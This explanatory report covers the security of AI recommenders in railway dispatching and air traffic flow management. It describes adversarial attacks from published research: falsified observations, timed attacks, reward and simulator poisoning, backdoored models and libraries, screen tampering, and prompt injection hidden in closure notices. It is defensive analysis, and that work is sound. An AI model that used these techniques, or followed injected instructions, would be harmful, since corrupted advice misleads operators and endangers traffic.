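# Cyberattack resilience of AI decision systems in railway and air traffic control, and why proof-of-concept work leaves out certification and long-term security

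## What AI recommenders do in railway and air traffic control rooms

Staff in railway and air traffic control rooms monitor traffic and change the plan when something disrupts it. An AI recommender is a system that uses a learned model to propose such changes to a human operator, who may accept or reject them. It might propose which of two trains should go first through a junction, or which flights should leave late so that an airport does not get more arrivals than it can land. Cyberattack resilience is how reliable this advice remains when someone deliberately corrupts the data, software or communication links behind it, and how quickly the system recovers. Much of the research on this resilience uses prototypes in simulators, not tools that an authority has approved and that someone must keep secure for decades.

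### What a train dispatcher decides

On the German main-line network, a signal setter and a train dispatcher share control of a train. The signal setter handles the safety-related operation of signals and points (movable rails that steer a train from one track to another) in a small, clearly bounded area. The dispatcher watches a whole corridor or larger network and coordinates the signal setters. Zieger and Richta (2025), in *DB InfraGO's Automated Dispatching Assistant ADA-PMB*, describe this division of labour at DB InfraGO, the company that manages the tracks. Dispatchers there have often worked from experience or prepared scenarios, and they usually give instructions by telephone.

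Most of a dispatcher's decisions concern conflicts, such as when two trains need the same section of track at the same time or a closure blocks a section that a train was due to use. A late train can also hold up another service that needs its carriages or crew. The dispatcher can reorder the trains, send one over a different track or line, move a stop to another platform or adjust speeds.

A dispatcher may have to decide, for example, whether a fast train running three minutes late should overtake a slower, punctual train at the next station. Overtaking makes the slower train wait, but otherwise the fast train is stuck behind it and stays late at every later stop. Either choice can create new conflicts further on, because a busy timetable has little slack.

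The scale of railway operations makes it hard to reschedule trains well by hand. Mussi, Losapio and colleagues (2024), in *AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures*, put German traffic at more than 40,000 train journeys a day and count over 12,000 switches and 32,000 signals on the Swiss federal network. Rescheduling trains on networks like these is NP-hard, which means no known method solves every large case exactly in a practical time, but the dispatcher needs an answer within minutes.

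### Flow managers and air traffic controllers

In aviation, different people plan traffic and separate aircraft. Flow managers work hours or days ahead, comparing the number of flights expected to use an airport or a piece of airspace with the number it can handle. Controllers keep individual aircraft a safe distance apart, working minutes ahead.

In Europe, the intergovernmental organisation EUROCONTROL coordinates air traffic flow management as the "Network Manager". Its handbook, *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025), divides the work by date. Strategic planning takes place seven or more days before the flights and looks for large, predictable events such as air shows or military exercises. Pre-tactical planning takes place over the next six days and produces a daily plan, which staff adjust on the day in response to storms, staff shortages or equipment failures.

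Airspace capacity depends largely on how many aircraft controllers can follow at once. Each team of controllers looks after a block of airspace, called a sector. When a forecast shows too many flights for a sector, flow managers first look for more capacity, for instance by splitting the sector between two teams. They can also move traffic to where there is room by rerouting flights or changing their altitude. When those options run out, they regulate demand by giving flights later departure times, or slots. The flow management position, the local desk attached to an area control centre, makes the final decision on a regulation. The Network Manager remains responsible for measures that cross several areas, such as a large rerouting.

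The United States has similar tools under other names. The Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* defines a ground delay program as a process that holds aircraft on the ground and assigns them arrival slots at a congested airport. In an example from the FAA's *Traffic Management Initiatives*, low cloud and poor visibility reduce arrivals at Boston, so flights due there between 1800 and 2200 are delayed, whichever airport they leave from. A ground stop is a harsher measure that keeps all flights meeting some criterion from leaving, usually with little or no warning, and overrides every other measure.

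A bad flow decision delays flights or overloads a sector's controllers, while a bad separation decision can put two aircraft too close together. Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* that planning up to a week ahead leaves people ample time to review automated recommendations. A flow manager dealing with storms that same afternoon has less time, and a controller with two converging aircraft has no such time. Researchers are still working on AI for the controller's task, as the title of *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026) indicates.

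### One recommendation, from data to command

ADA-PMB, the dispatching assistant that DB InfraGO is piloting, illustrates the whole chain well because Zieger and Richta describe nearly every link in it.

Railway operations centres send the AI recommender a detailed track map showing every signal and stopping place, along with the timetable and a list of closures. They also send live location messages from the trains and the routes already set for them. All of this data has to cross a network before any calculation starts.

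The program then estimates the current state. It takes a snapshot of the incoming data and keeps only the area and period of interest, often the next 20 minutes. For each train, it works out the possible routes and speeds, and which routes exclude one another. Even a simple stretch between two main signals has ten possible speed profiles, because a train may pass through, brake to a stop or start again from standstill.

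ADA-PMB then has 60 seconds to search for the plan with the least total delay at passenger and freight customers' stops, taking train priorities into account. It ends with the best plan it has found and a bound, which is a total delay that no plan can go below. If the plan has 100 minutes of delay and the bound is 92, the gap is 8 per cent, so no other plan could reduce the delay by more than that. The program discards any result with a gap above 10 per cent. Because trains have moved during the search, it also compares the plan with the latest data before turning it into advice.

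The dispatcher sees that advice in a separate window, which shows the trains involved, the place and the time left to act. Other designs offer several options. Leyli-abadi and colleagues cite GridOptions, a tool in an electricity grid control room. It presents evidence for and against a range of actions so that operators don't follow or reject a single answer without thinking it through.

The dispatcher then reads the recommendation, finds the same trains in the main control system, judges whether the idea makes sense and telephones the signal setter, who carries it out. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, treats such choices as oversight, including every decision to accept or override a suggestion in air traffic control. It also lists workload as a reason why this oversight may fail. In Germany, dispatchers under heavy stress leave recommendations unused because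 they don't have time to look them up and make the call.

DB InfraGO therefore plans to build the assistant into the control system. The dispatcher would accept a recommendation with a click, and the software would forward it to the signal setter, who would accept or reject it. The two would need to talk only if they disagreed. This would be better for a busy dispatcher, but it would also change the security question, because a data link would relay recommendations between the two systems, which people do now.

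Air traffic flow management has a similar chain. As Pierre describes, EUROCONTROL's tactical system receives flight plans, airspace data, live data from air traffic control, position reports from airlines and weather information, and compares demand with capacity. Staff can simulate a measure before applying it. An AI recommender would come between that comparison and the staff's decision, and the "command to the field" would be a new departure time or route for an airline.

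Older safety systems sit beneath these chains and do not depend on the recommender. On the railway, the interlocking blocks any combination of routes and signals that could bring trains into conflict. In air traffic control, short-term conflict alert uses surveillance data to warn controllers when two aircraft look likely to come too close. The SESAR Joint Undertaking, the European air traffic research partnership, gives warning times of up to two minutes for such ground-based systems. The FAA's *ACAS Safety Letter* (2022) explains that an onboard collision avoidance system works independently of ground services and recommends a climb or descent to the pilots as a last resort. All these systems exist to prevent collisions, so they would not stop a dispatcher from sending a slow freight train ahead of an express, which is safe but can disrupt the timetable for a morning.

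### The kinds of model inside

ADA-PMB relies mainly on mathematical optimisation, in which people write down the goal and the rules, and a solver searches for the best plan that obeys them. Zieger and Richta give a legal reason for preferring it to machine learning alone. DB InfraGO must not discriminate between the train companies that use its tracks, and fairness is hard to show when nobody can explain a model's choices. With optimisation, DB InfraGO can support a plan by citing the gap between it and the solver's bound on the best possible plan.

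In supervised learning, a program adjusts a model until its predictions match the known answers in a set of examples, then applies the model to new cases. Aviation researchers have used it to predict flight delays from past records. ADA-PMB also has a supervised model, which learns from earlier traffic situations and their solutions to predict speed profiles. The solver uses these predictions as hints about where to search, but can discard them.

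That design limits what an attacker could gain by attacking the learned part. A corrupted hint should mostly delay or prevent recommendations, though it might change which of two plans is chosen when both fall within the 10 per cent margin. False train positions would do more harm, since the solver would then optimise its plan for the wrong traffic.

Reinforcement learning needs no stock of correct answers. A program, the agent, learns by trial and reward which action to take in each situation. In the standard formulation that Mussi and colleagues use, the agent observes a state $s_t$ at time step $t$ and takes an action $a_t$. It receives a reward $R(s_t, a_t)$, and the world moves to a new state $s'$ with probability $P(s' \mid s_t, a_t)$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability of each action in each state, and training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward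 over $H$ steps:

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=1}^{H} R(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

For a railway, the state could be the position of every train, an action could be to proceed or wait, and the reward could be a penalty for each minute of delay. The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of trains. With three choices per train, ten trains have 59,049 joint actions at every step. Researchers therefore often treat each train as its own agent and train the agents to cooperate, which is called multi-agent reinforcement learning. Trained agents can produce recommendations quickly, which is much of their appeal in a control room.

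### Flatland, BlueSky and AI4REALNET

An agent that learns by trial and error cannot be trained with real passengers aboard, so this research depends on simulators. Two of them, both open-source, appear often.

Flatland is a railway simulator that the Swiss and German railways developed with AI researchers. It reduces a network to a two-dimensional grid on which each train is an agent that takes one action per time step. Users can generate their own networks and timetables and add breakdowns that immobilise a train for several steps. By mid-2024, three public competitions had produced a set of standard solutions to compare new ones against. The breakdowns are events on the track, so to simulate an attack, researchers have to separately add false information about what is happening there.

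BlueSky simulates air traffic. Delft University of Technology has led its development since 2013. It combines models of aircraft performance with a worldwide navigation database, and it can also use a EUROCONTROL data set that covers 295 aircraft types. It is modular, so a researcher can replace one part, such as the autopilot or the conflict detection, without changing the rest.

AI4REALNET, a research project with European Union and Swiss funding, uses both, along with a third simulator for electricity grids. Its official description, CORDIS's *AI-based decision-making for critical systems operations*, lists two main goals. The first is to develop better decision-making methods built on supervised and reinforcement learning, and the second is to speed up the development and testing of such methods in open simulators. The Portuguese research institute INESC TEC coordinates the project. The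 project profile *AI4REALNET* lists partners including the Swiss Federal Railways, the German rail programme Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the air navigation provider NAV Portugal and the grid operators TenneT and RTE, as well as universities and research institutes.

The project has six use cases, two for each type of network. In one railway case, an assistant recommends dispatching options to a human. In the other, the AI goes beyond recommending and reschedules trains itself while a person supervises. In one air traffic case, the assistant helps divide a sector so that no controller is overloaded, and it may either recommend a split or carry it out, depending on the level of automation. The other air traffic case covers routes and sectors when the military closes off airspace. The project also plans security testing. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the year to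 September 2025, mentions perturbation agents, which are test programs that imitate cyberattacks and failures by disturbing a recommender's inputs.

### Robustness, resilience, security, certification and proof of concept

Robustness is how well a system keeps its performance while its inputs are disturbed. Resilience is how well it absorbs a loss of performance and recovers. Security is the protection of the system, including its data and links, from deliberate misuse or distortion. Certification is a formal finding by an authority or accredited body that a defined system meets defined requirements. A proof of concept is a prototype that is built to show that a method can work and is not intended for service.

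A system can have one of these qualities and lack another. A recommender that still gives good advice when a tenth of the train positions are slightly wrong is robust to that error, but it is insecure if an outsider with a stolen password can replace the model. A recommender that fails whenever its data feed drops out, but is back at full performance two minutes after the feed returns, is resilient without being very robust. A certificate covers a system as the assessors found it, so a software flaw discovered a year later can leave an approved system open to attack. A prototype may also be well protected but uncertified because nobody has applied for a certificate.

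Certification is also different from certified robustness, which is a mathematical proof that a model's output cannot change while its inputs stay within a stated range. That proof need not involve any authority. In *Challenges and new Directions for the Certification of AI and Advanced Automation*, Lanzi, Spiller and colleagues quote the definition in European aviation law, which requires an appropriate assessment and a certificate attesting compliance with the applicable rules. They add that safety is not an intrinsic property of an AI-based system, because the effect of an AI component depends on the other systems, people, procedures and conditions around it. Good results in Flatland are therefore evidence about a recommender's model, but they provide rather little evidence about the control room where a dispatcher would have to use it.

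## How an attacker can change what a learned model recommends

A recommender's advice depends on the live data it receives, the examples or simulator it learned from, the file that holds the trained model, and the software that carries its answer to a screen. Someone who can alter any of these can alter the advice. The points where this could happen make up the system's attack surface. A threat model sets out which of these an attacker can reach, how much the attacker knows, and what the attacker wants.

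The US standards institute NIST (2025) groups attacks on machine learning by their goal. An integrity attack makes a model give wrong answers that suit the attacker. An availability attack makes it slow or useless, and a privacy attack extracts information about the model or its training data. A privacy attack doesn't change the model's advice, but it can give the attacker a copy of the model to practise on. NIST also groups attackers by how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker knows everything about it, including its weights (the numbers it learned in training). A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how it works inside and has to use the same interfaces as ordinary users.

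### False live data

In most research on attacking reinforcement learning, the attacker leaves the model unchanged and falsifies its inputs. This requires control of a sensor, or a way to insert or change messages sent to the recommender.

Suppose a model recommends which of two trains goes first through a junction. It scores "train A first" at 0.52 and "train B first" at 0.48, so it recommends A. Each second of delay reported for train A lowers A's score by 0.002. If an attacker adds a false delay of 25 seconds to the report, A's score falls by 25 × 0.002 = 0.05, to 0.47, and the model recommends B. Train A will then have to wait, even though it is on time.

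Any false delay above 20 seconds would reverse the recommendation, because the two scores are equal at 20 seconds. If the scores had started at 0.90 and 0.10, the attacker would have needed more than 400 seconds, and a dispatcher is much more likely to notice when a punctual train appears nearly seven minutes late. Close decisions are therefore the easiest to reverse, but reversing them may also achieve the least, since a good model gives two options similar scores when they would have similar results.

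Real neural networks are less regular than this straight-line example. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, note that these networks are very sensitive to small input changes, especially when they have many inputs. Small, well-chosen changes can together reverse even a strong recommendation.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, wrote the formal version of this attack. The true state of the world is $s$, but the agent receives $\nu(s)$, where $\nu$ is the attacker's rule for falsifying states. The agent chooses its action from $\pi(a \mid \nu(s))$. The world then moves on from $s$, and the reward depends on what really happened. The false state must lie in an allowed set $B(s)$, and the attacker picks $\nu$ to make the agent's expected total reward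 as small as possible:

$$\min_{\nu}\; \mathbb{E}_{a_t \sim \pi(\cdot \mid \nu(s_t))}\left[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k+1} \,\middle|\, s_t = s\right] \quad \text{with } \nu(s) \in B(s) \text{ for every } s$$

Here $r$ is the reward at each step, and $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, gives later rewards less weight. In the two-train example, $s$ contains "A is on time" and $\nu(s)$ contains "A is 25 seconds late". The attack works if $B(s)$ allows errors of up to 30 seconds, but fails if it allows only 15.

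A claim that a recommender is robust therefore means little without its $B(s)$. Researchers often set one limit, $\epsilon$, on how far any input may move. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that newer defences can weaken attacks within such a limit even when $\epsilon$ is large. But a single limit is a poor fit for some railway data, because an attacker can change a reported delay by a little or a lot but can only switch a track's reported status between open and closed.

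Zhang and colleagues also showed that the best policy in normal conditions can be a poor one under attack. In their three-state example, the policy that is optimal without an attacker earns no reward once the attacker swaps the states the agent observes, while a policy that acts at random still earns some. They also proved an upper limit on the damage, which shrinks as false data has less effect on the probabilities of the agent's actions. The limit is loose, and with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a common value, it is informative only if false data can shift those probabilities by less than about one percentage point.

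The best way to detect false live data is to measure the same quantity independently. Plausibility checks would catch a train that appears to jump ten kilometres, but they would miss a false 25-second delay, because trains often run 25 seconds late.

### Choosing the moment

Each accepted recommendation changes the traffic that the next one has to deal with. An attacker who can falsify every step can do at least as much harm as one who can falsify only a few, but each false report may add to the risk of discovery. An attacker who chooses when to act can therefore do more harm with the same number of changes. Timing and planning can also make an attack more harmful than one that spoils each decision separately and ignores the later effects.

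*Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) introduced the timed attack using Atari video games. The attacker altered the game image only when the agent strongly preferred one action over another. In Pong, a simple tennis game, a false image makes no difference while the ball is far away, but it makes the agent lose the point when the ball reaches the paddle. Across five games, the timed attack reduced the agents' reward as much as altering every step did, with a quarter of the changes. Wu and colleagues describe a timed attack on a learned air traffic control agent that also did about as much harm as frequent attacks while changing less.

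Lin and colleagues also used a program that chose a bad state for the agent to end up in, planned a series of actions leading there, and falsified each image so that the agent would take the next action. It succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time. An attack that looks only for the worst immediate action could miss such a route, because the early steps may look harmless.

On a railway, a false delay report would have little effect on a train with an empty line ahead, but just before an overtaking decision it could leave a fast train behind a slow one for the next hour. Several small errors could also bring trains to a busy junction at the same time, even though each recommendation along the way looked reasonable.

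Errors can build up inside the agent as well as on the track. Some agents carry a memory from one step to the next. *ARB4WM* (2026), a benchmark for such agents, attacks every $n$th observation to test whether occasional false readings accumulate in that memory. He, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning*, trained an attacker to take account of its own earlier changes. It did about 3 per cent better than previous attacks that already looked ahead to future rewards, so most of the benefit seems to come from looking ahead rather than from taking account of earlier changes.

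### Two transport experiments

Controlling road traffic signals is similar to dispatching trains, because both involve deciding who goes first through a junction. In *A Minimally Informed Black-Box Fake-Report Attack on DRL Traffic-Signal Control*, Saleh, Lazos and Abdel-Rahman (2026) simulated a real junction in Cologne. Every ten seconds, a reinforcement learning agent chose one of eight signal settings based on the reported queues and waiting times in eight lanes. The attacker could only add fake vehicles to the reported queues on one of the four roads leading into the junction.

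| Attack | Average wait, up to 10 fake vehicles per lane | Average wait, up to 20 fake vehicles per lane |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3 s | 5.3 s |
| Random number of fake vehicles | 9.8 s | 16.2 s |
| Guided by an imitation of the agent | 15.4 s | 27.2 s |
| Always the largest allowed number | 17.5 s | 28.4 s |
| Only at "critical" moments | 5.2 s | 5.3 s |

The agent gave the attacker's road more green time, which delayed drivers on the other three roads. With ten fake vehicles per lane, their average wait rose from 3.2 to 14.8 seconds, while the wait on the attacker's road fell slightly. Saleh and colleagues repeated the imitation-guided attack on five separately trained agents, and all five performed worse.

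The timed attack failed completely. It altered only about 4 per cent of decisions because hardly any met its definition of critical. Saleh and colleagues say it would need new settings for each scenario. A timing rule that works in video games may therefore need much adjustment before it works on traffic.

An older fixed timetable of signals at the junction gave an average wait of 38.9 seconds in the same scenario. Even with 20 fake vehicles per lane, the learned agent gave a shorter average wait, so an operator who went back to the timetable for fear of this attack would have made drivers wait longer on average.

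Zongo, Fotiadis and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Small UAS Separation Assurance*, tested the effect of false positions in the air traffic simulator BlueSky. Small delivery drones followed two routes that crossed and later merged, and a learned policy adjusted their speeds to keep them apart. Each drone relied on its own satellite position and those broadcast by its neighbours, so corrupted signals could distort every position it used. At each step, the simulated adversary had a set probability of replacing a drone's observations with harmful versions, which moved positions by up to 60 metres.

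Zongo and colleagues counted a near mid-air collision whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other. An ordinary policy produced almost none until the adversary corrupted about 25 per cent of observations. The count then rose steeply to about 18 per simulated episode at 95 per cent. A policy trained against such attacks stayed near zero up to about 35 per cent and reached about five at 95 per cent. A test that stopped at 20 per cent and counted only near-collisions would have shown almost no difference between the two policies, although the one trained against attacks kept the drones further apart.

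The adversary decided separately at each step whether to interfere. A real attacker can instead capture a satellite receiver and shift its reported position so gradually that every movement looks natural. Zongo and colleagues did not test such persistent attacks, but they expect their hardened policy to lose some of its advantage against them.

In both experiments, the agent's choice took effect without anyone approving it. A dispatcher could reject bad advice, but the advice would look sensible if the control system showed the same false delay that the recommender had used.

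### Corrupted training

An attacker can also change what a model learns. This is called poisoning, and it requires access to the training examples, the correct answers attached to them or the rewards. The attacker may need that access months before the recommender gives any advice.

Some poisoning makes a model worse at everything, which ordinary performance tests usually reveal. Targeted poisoning changes the answer in only a few cases, so average scores can stay high. A backdoor is a hidden rule that changes the model's behavior only when a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in its input. In most backdoor attacks, the attacker needs access twice, first to plant the rule and later to put the trigger into the live data.

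Regular retraining gives an attacker more chances to corrupt a model. NIST describes attack detectors for industrial plants that operators retrain on recent data to keep up with gradual changes in the plant. An attacker can add false signals to that data so that the detector later treats a real attack as normal. False traffic records could corrupt the learned part of DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant in the same way, although that part only gives hints to the solver.

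Reward poisoning requires larger changes to the rewards in some tasks than in others. *When Can You Poison Rewards?* (2026) studied a simplified family of tasks in which rewards and movements between states follow linear formulas. In the vulnerable tasks, the attacker needed smaller and smaller changes as the agent adopted the behaviour the attacker wanted. In the robust tasks, the changes had to stay large throughout, so the attack was never efficient.

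Attackers can also target reinforcement learning through the simulator used for training. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, considered a malicious developer who releases a doctored simulator but cannot see or change the rewards of anyone who uses it. The simulator occasionally shows the agent a trigger, then produces bad outcomes unless the agent responds as the attacker wants. The agent learns this response but otherwise learns its task normally, so it passes ordinary tests. Rathbun and colleagues then transferred an agent to a small real robot at a model intersection. The robot crossed safely without the trigger but accelerated and crashed when the trigger was present.

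Flatland and BlueSky are open-source, so users can inspect the code or compare their copy with the original. They would need to do one or the other, because good test scores would not rule out a change of this kind. When many agents train together, an attacker can also use one agent to attack another. In *Fox in the Henhouse* (2025), the attacker plants a backdoor in the victim agent solely through the behaviour of another agent that the victim interacts with during training.

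### Tampered models and components

Most teams download training libraries, and sometimes finished models, so an attacker can reach the model through a supplier, a public repository or the server that stores it.

Vyas, Caron and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Training-time Poisoning*, built two such attacks and tested them on six Atari games. One hid a backdoor in the component that stores an agent's experience during training. Retraining from scratch didn't help, because the same component corrupted the new model. The other attack changed a few weights in a finished model, needed no training data, and evaded two published defences against backdoors.

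A digital fingerprint shows whether a model file has changed since its developer approved it. It would expose the altered weights but not the corrupted component, because the approved model already contained that backdoor. Finding the corruption would require inspecting the library or replacing it with a clean copy. Vyas and colleagues point to a precedent in ordinary software, a malicious package called torchtriton that targeted users of the machine-learning library PyTorch. Their own triggers were patterns in game images. A railway trigger would have to be something like a rare combination of delays, which is probably harder to produce on demand.

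### Surrounding software, displays and hidden instructions

NIST's taxonomy leaves attacks on the computers that run a model to ordinary cybersecurity. These attacks could be the most serious for an operator, because an intruder with administrator rights doesn't have to fool the model. The intruder could change the priority given to freight trains, restore an outdated model or stop the program. Access logs might reveal this, as would a comparison of the installed software with the approved version. Staff could also run recorded inputs through a clean copy of the model and check whether it gave the same advice.

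An attacker who controls the dispatcher's workstation, or the link to it, can change what appears on the screen without affecting the recommender itself. They could swap two train numbers, hide a warning or delay a recommendation until it is useless. Comparing what the recommender sent with what the screen displayed would expose the change, unless the attacker could edit both records. If the software forwards accepted recommendations to the signal setter, as DB InfraGO plans, an altered message could also give the dispatcher and the signal setter different advice, which they might not notice unless they spoke.

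Language models have an additional weakness, because they receive instructions and information both as text. In an attack called indirect prompt injection, someone hides an instruction in a document that the model will read. NIST lists this as a threat to integrity, availability and privacy. If a language model summarised closure notices for a dispatcher, anyone able to write or edit a notice could try to make the model leave a notice out of the summary. A person who reads the original notices could catch the omission, and running the model again without the suspicious passage would help to confirm the cause. The attack wouldn't work on an agent that receives only numbers, such as train positions and speeds.

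### The dispute over realism

Many of these attacks assume an attacker with privileged access. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (2026) gives its attacker full access to the model's weights, as many earlier papers did. Researchers usually defend such tests as audits. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that they can expose weaknesses that milder tests miss. A system that withstands an attacker who knows everything should also withstand one who knows less, if both can make the same changes.

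An attacker who has the model's weights can compute gradients, which show how to change each input for the greatest effect, but sceptics say real attackers don't do this. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detection, cites earlier work that found no concrete evidence of any real attacker using gradients to evade detection. It argues that simple changes made without any knowledge of the model are more practical. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews well-known "real-world" cases and argues that some assume an attacker who passes up an easier way to reach the same goal. On a railway, an attacker who can alter train position reports in transit may find it easier to block them.

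NIST's account of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages supports the sceptics. Researchers looked at 4,600 pages that the detector had marked as uncertain and found 100 designed to fool it. Their designers had used simple tricks such as cropping, masking and blurring images.

Some newer research assumes an attacker who knows less. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) assumes one who learns only from recordings of the task and cannot see inside the model. But this attacker can still read and alter the live inputs at every step, and gaining that access may be the hardest part of attacking a well-defended network.

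In a further comparison in the Cologne experiment, with ten fake vehicles per lane, an attacker with full knowledge of the agent raised the average wait to 17.0 seconds, and one using an imitation of the agent raised it to 16.4 seconds. Always reporting the longest allowed queue, which requires no knowledge of the agent, did just as well. The sceptics were right that the attacker didn't need gradients, but the attack was still serious. Keeping the model secret would have prevented very little of it, because the attacker mainly needed to be able to send reports that the agent trusted.

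Knowledge may matter more when an attacker has more false reports to choose from. At the junction, the best false report was obvious because the attacker could only make one road's queues look longer. When Saleh and colleagues let the fully informed attacker raise or lower any of the 16 reported numbers, the average wait reached 56.4 seconds, longer than under the fixed timetable. They consider that attack unrealistic for a roadside attacker. It would be more realistic for an intruder inside a control centre's network, where one link may carry the positions of every train in the area.

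## Where railway recommenders are exposed

Most dispatching software that railways used in 2026 based its advice on rules and mathematical optimisation, with little or no machine learning, so false data is a greater danger to it than a poisoned model. An older weakness, unrelated to AI, is that railways stop trains when safety is in doubt, so anyone who can create that doubt can cause delays.

### Dispatching tools in 2026

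The Swiss Federal Railways (SBB) developed its Rail Control System (RCS) in 2009. International Railway Journal lists four parts: a display of the actual and desired state of the network, driving advice for train drivers, a tool for managing trains at bottlenecks, and a channel for messages about incidents. Two other Swiss railways and the Belgian track company Infrabel have also adopted it. Little of RCS appears to be learned from data. Leyli-abadi and colleagues note that traditional traffic management systems rely heavily on operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling.

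DB InfraGO's assistant ADA-PMB is newer and still being rolled out. Richta (2025), who heads the company's work on operational algorithms, says the first pilot was in 2020 on Berlin's S-Bahn (suburban railway), where all trains run at similar speeds. A pilot with mixed traffic followed between Frankfurt and Hanau in November 2022, and the Berlin pilot has since ended. Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB* lists four regions with the tool: the Frankfurt area, the Munich–Lindau and Stuttgart–Plochingen lines, and lines in North Rhine-Westphalia. DB InfraGO plans to build it into dispatchers' workstations by the end of 2027.

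ADA-PMB uses its learned hints only for trains whose previous solution is no longer usable, so the "AI-based" label can mislead. Richta says the hints improve performance by up to about 10 per cent. DB InfraGO also tested a learned model that predicted whether two trains should swap places, but it brought no significant improvement and the company doesn't use it.

In Frankfurt, staff followed 7,183 recommendations about the order in which trains should merge and did not follow 3,048, an acceptance rate of about 70 per cent. Trains that ran as suggested improved their punctuality by about 100 seconds on average, though the effect varied widely from place to place. Staff may not have followed the other 30 per cent because they were too busy or had local knowledge that the program lacked, so these cases are not evidence that staff can spot manipulated advice.

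On parts of the Munich–Lindau line, no dispatcher watches the traffic, and since 2025 signal setters there have used ADA-PMB themselves. DB InfraGO's planned design would send advice for such stretches straight to the signal setter, who checks that the move is safe and carries it out. That leaves one person instead of two to question a poor recommendation. Signal setters also watch a smaller area than dispatchers, so they are less likely to notice that a safe move will delay trains 50 kilometres away.

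A second Deutsche Bahn tool, KI Dispo, depends much more on learning than ADA-PMB does. Richta and Deutsch (2024), in *ADA-PMB & KI Dispo*, describe it as reinforcement learning combined with simulation. It advises dispatchers who work for train companies and manage trains and resources, not the track. Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* describes what appears to be the same tool. After a pilot on the Stuttgart S-Bahn, the company is introducing it in the Rhine-Main and Munich networks. Dispatchers can play a forecast forward before they decide. Deutsche Bahn credits the tool with making up delays of "up to eight minutes" in Stuttgart, a maximum that doesn't indicate the average. The attacks researchers have demonstrated on learned traffic signals and drones are more relevant to KI Dispo than to ADA-PMB.

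The most ambitious German system is still a prototype. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *Artificial Intelligence in the Capacity and Traffic Management System*, developers are training it with reinforcement learning to largely automate planning and dispatching. It runs in a simulation of a small section of the network, and its first operational use should begin in Stuttgart in 2029. False data could then change train traffic without a dispatcher approving the change.

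Many tools elsewhere are also at the trial stage. The British train company Avanti West Coast is running a year-long trial of optimisation software. Staff enter line closures, speed restrictions or incidents, and the software proposes a new timetable. Global Railway Review's *Rail Timetable optimisation for Better Service* reports that the software also stores each scenario for reuse. A false entry could therefore resurface months later unless someone checks the stored plans. Europe's Rail's *Artificial Intelligence and Automation Take Centre Stage at the Real-Time Intelligence Event* (2026) describes a Swedish event in May 2026 where developers demonstrated AI tools for finding and resolving train conflicts.

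### The data behind the advice

*Potenzial von KI im Bahnbetrieb* (Richta, 2025) warns that false, inaccurate or incomplete data almost inevitably lead to wrong results. Extra checking programs catch some of these errors but usually not all. Many errors are innocent, because staff enter some of the data by hand and older systems sometimes use a data field differently from how it is documented. Attacks are harder to recognise because strange values also appear without them.

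The table gives the likely effects of bad data on a recommender that uses each source.

| Data | Usual supplier | Effect of a false value | Effect of a missing value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train positions and delays | Signalling systems, satellite receivers on trains | The wrong train goes first | The plan treats a stopped train as moving |
| Track occupancy and set routes | Interlockings | Trains avoid a free track, or the advice includes a route that the interlocking refuses | The plan uses an outdated picture of the track |
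| Closures and speed limits | Track company staff | Needless detours or waiting | Advice that nobody can carry out |
| Timetable and train priorities | Track company, using train companies' requests | The plan favours the wrong train | The plan omits a stop or a whole train |
| Rolling stock and crew | Train companies | A train waits for a crew that is already there | The plan separates a train from its next crew |
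| Forecasts from other areas and companies | Neighbouring control areas, train companies' dispatchers | One area's error spreads to the next | The plan relies on a cruder forecast |

Authentication allows a receiver to check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it on the way. The published descriptions of ADA-PMB and KI Dispo do not specify which feeds are authenticated, so nobody outside Deutsche Bahn can judge how easily an intruder could insert false values. Richta does mention faulty access permissions among the common problems with data links. Even with authentication, someone using a stolen password can send false data that passes the check, because the check only confirms that a message came from the right computer or account.

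Deutsche Bahn's arrival forecasts show why the security of user accounts matters. A learned model calculates them from timetables, past journeys and live satellite positions. The company's AI dispatching project also uses these forecasts, so an error in them can change its advice. heise online's *Forecasting machine* reports that the model reaches its limits when a points failure comes on top of other disruption, and that dispatchers at DB InfraGO and regional train companies can enter better estimates by hand. These manual entries are most valuable in a disruption, when colleagues have the least time to check them.

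Position data is often less exact than it looks on a screen. Railways commonly locate a train by the section of track it occupies. If a train breaks down in a long section, the control system may not show a problem until the train is due in the next one. A lost or delayed message has much the same effect.

As a last step, ADA-PMB compares its plan with the latest data, but this is only a partial defence. The comparison would miss a false position that the same feed kept repeating, because the plan and the latest data would contain the same error. Zieger and Richta explain that each run takes hints from the previous solution, so a plan based on false positions could also slow the first run after the feed recovers.

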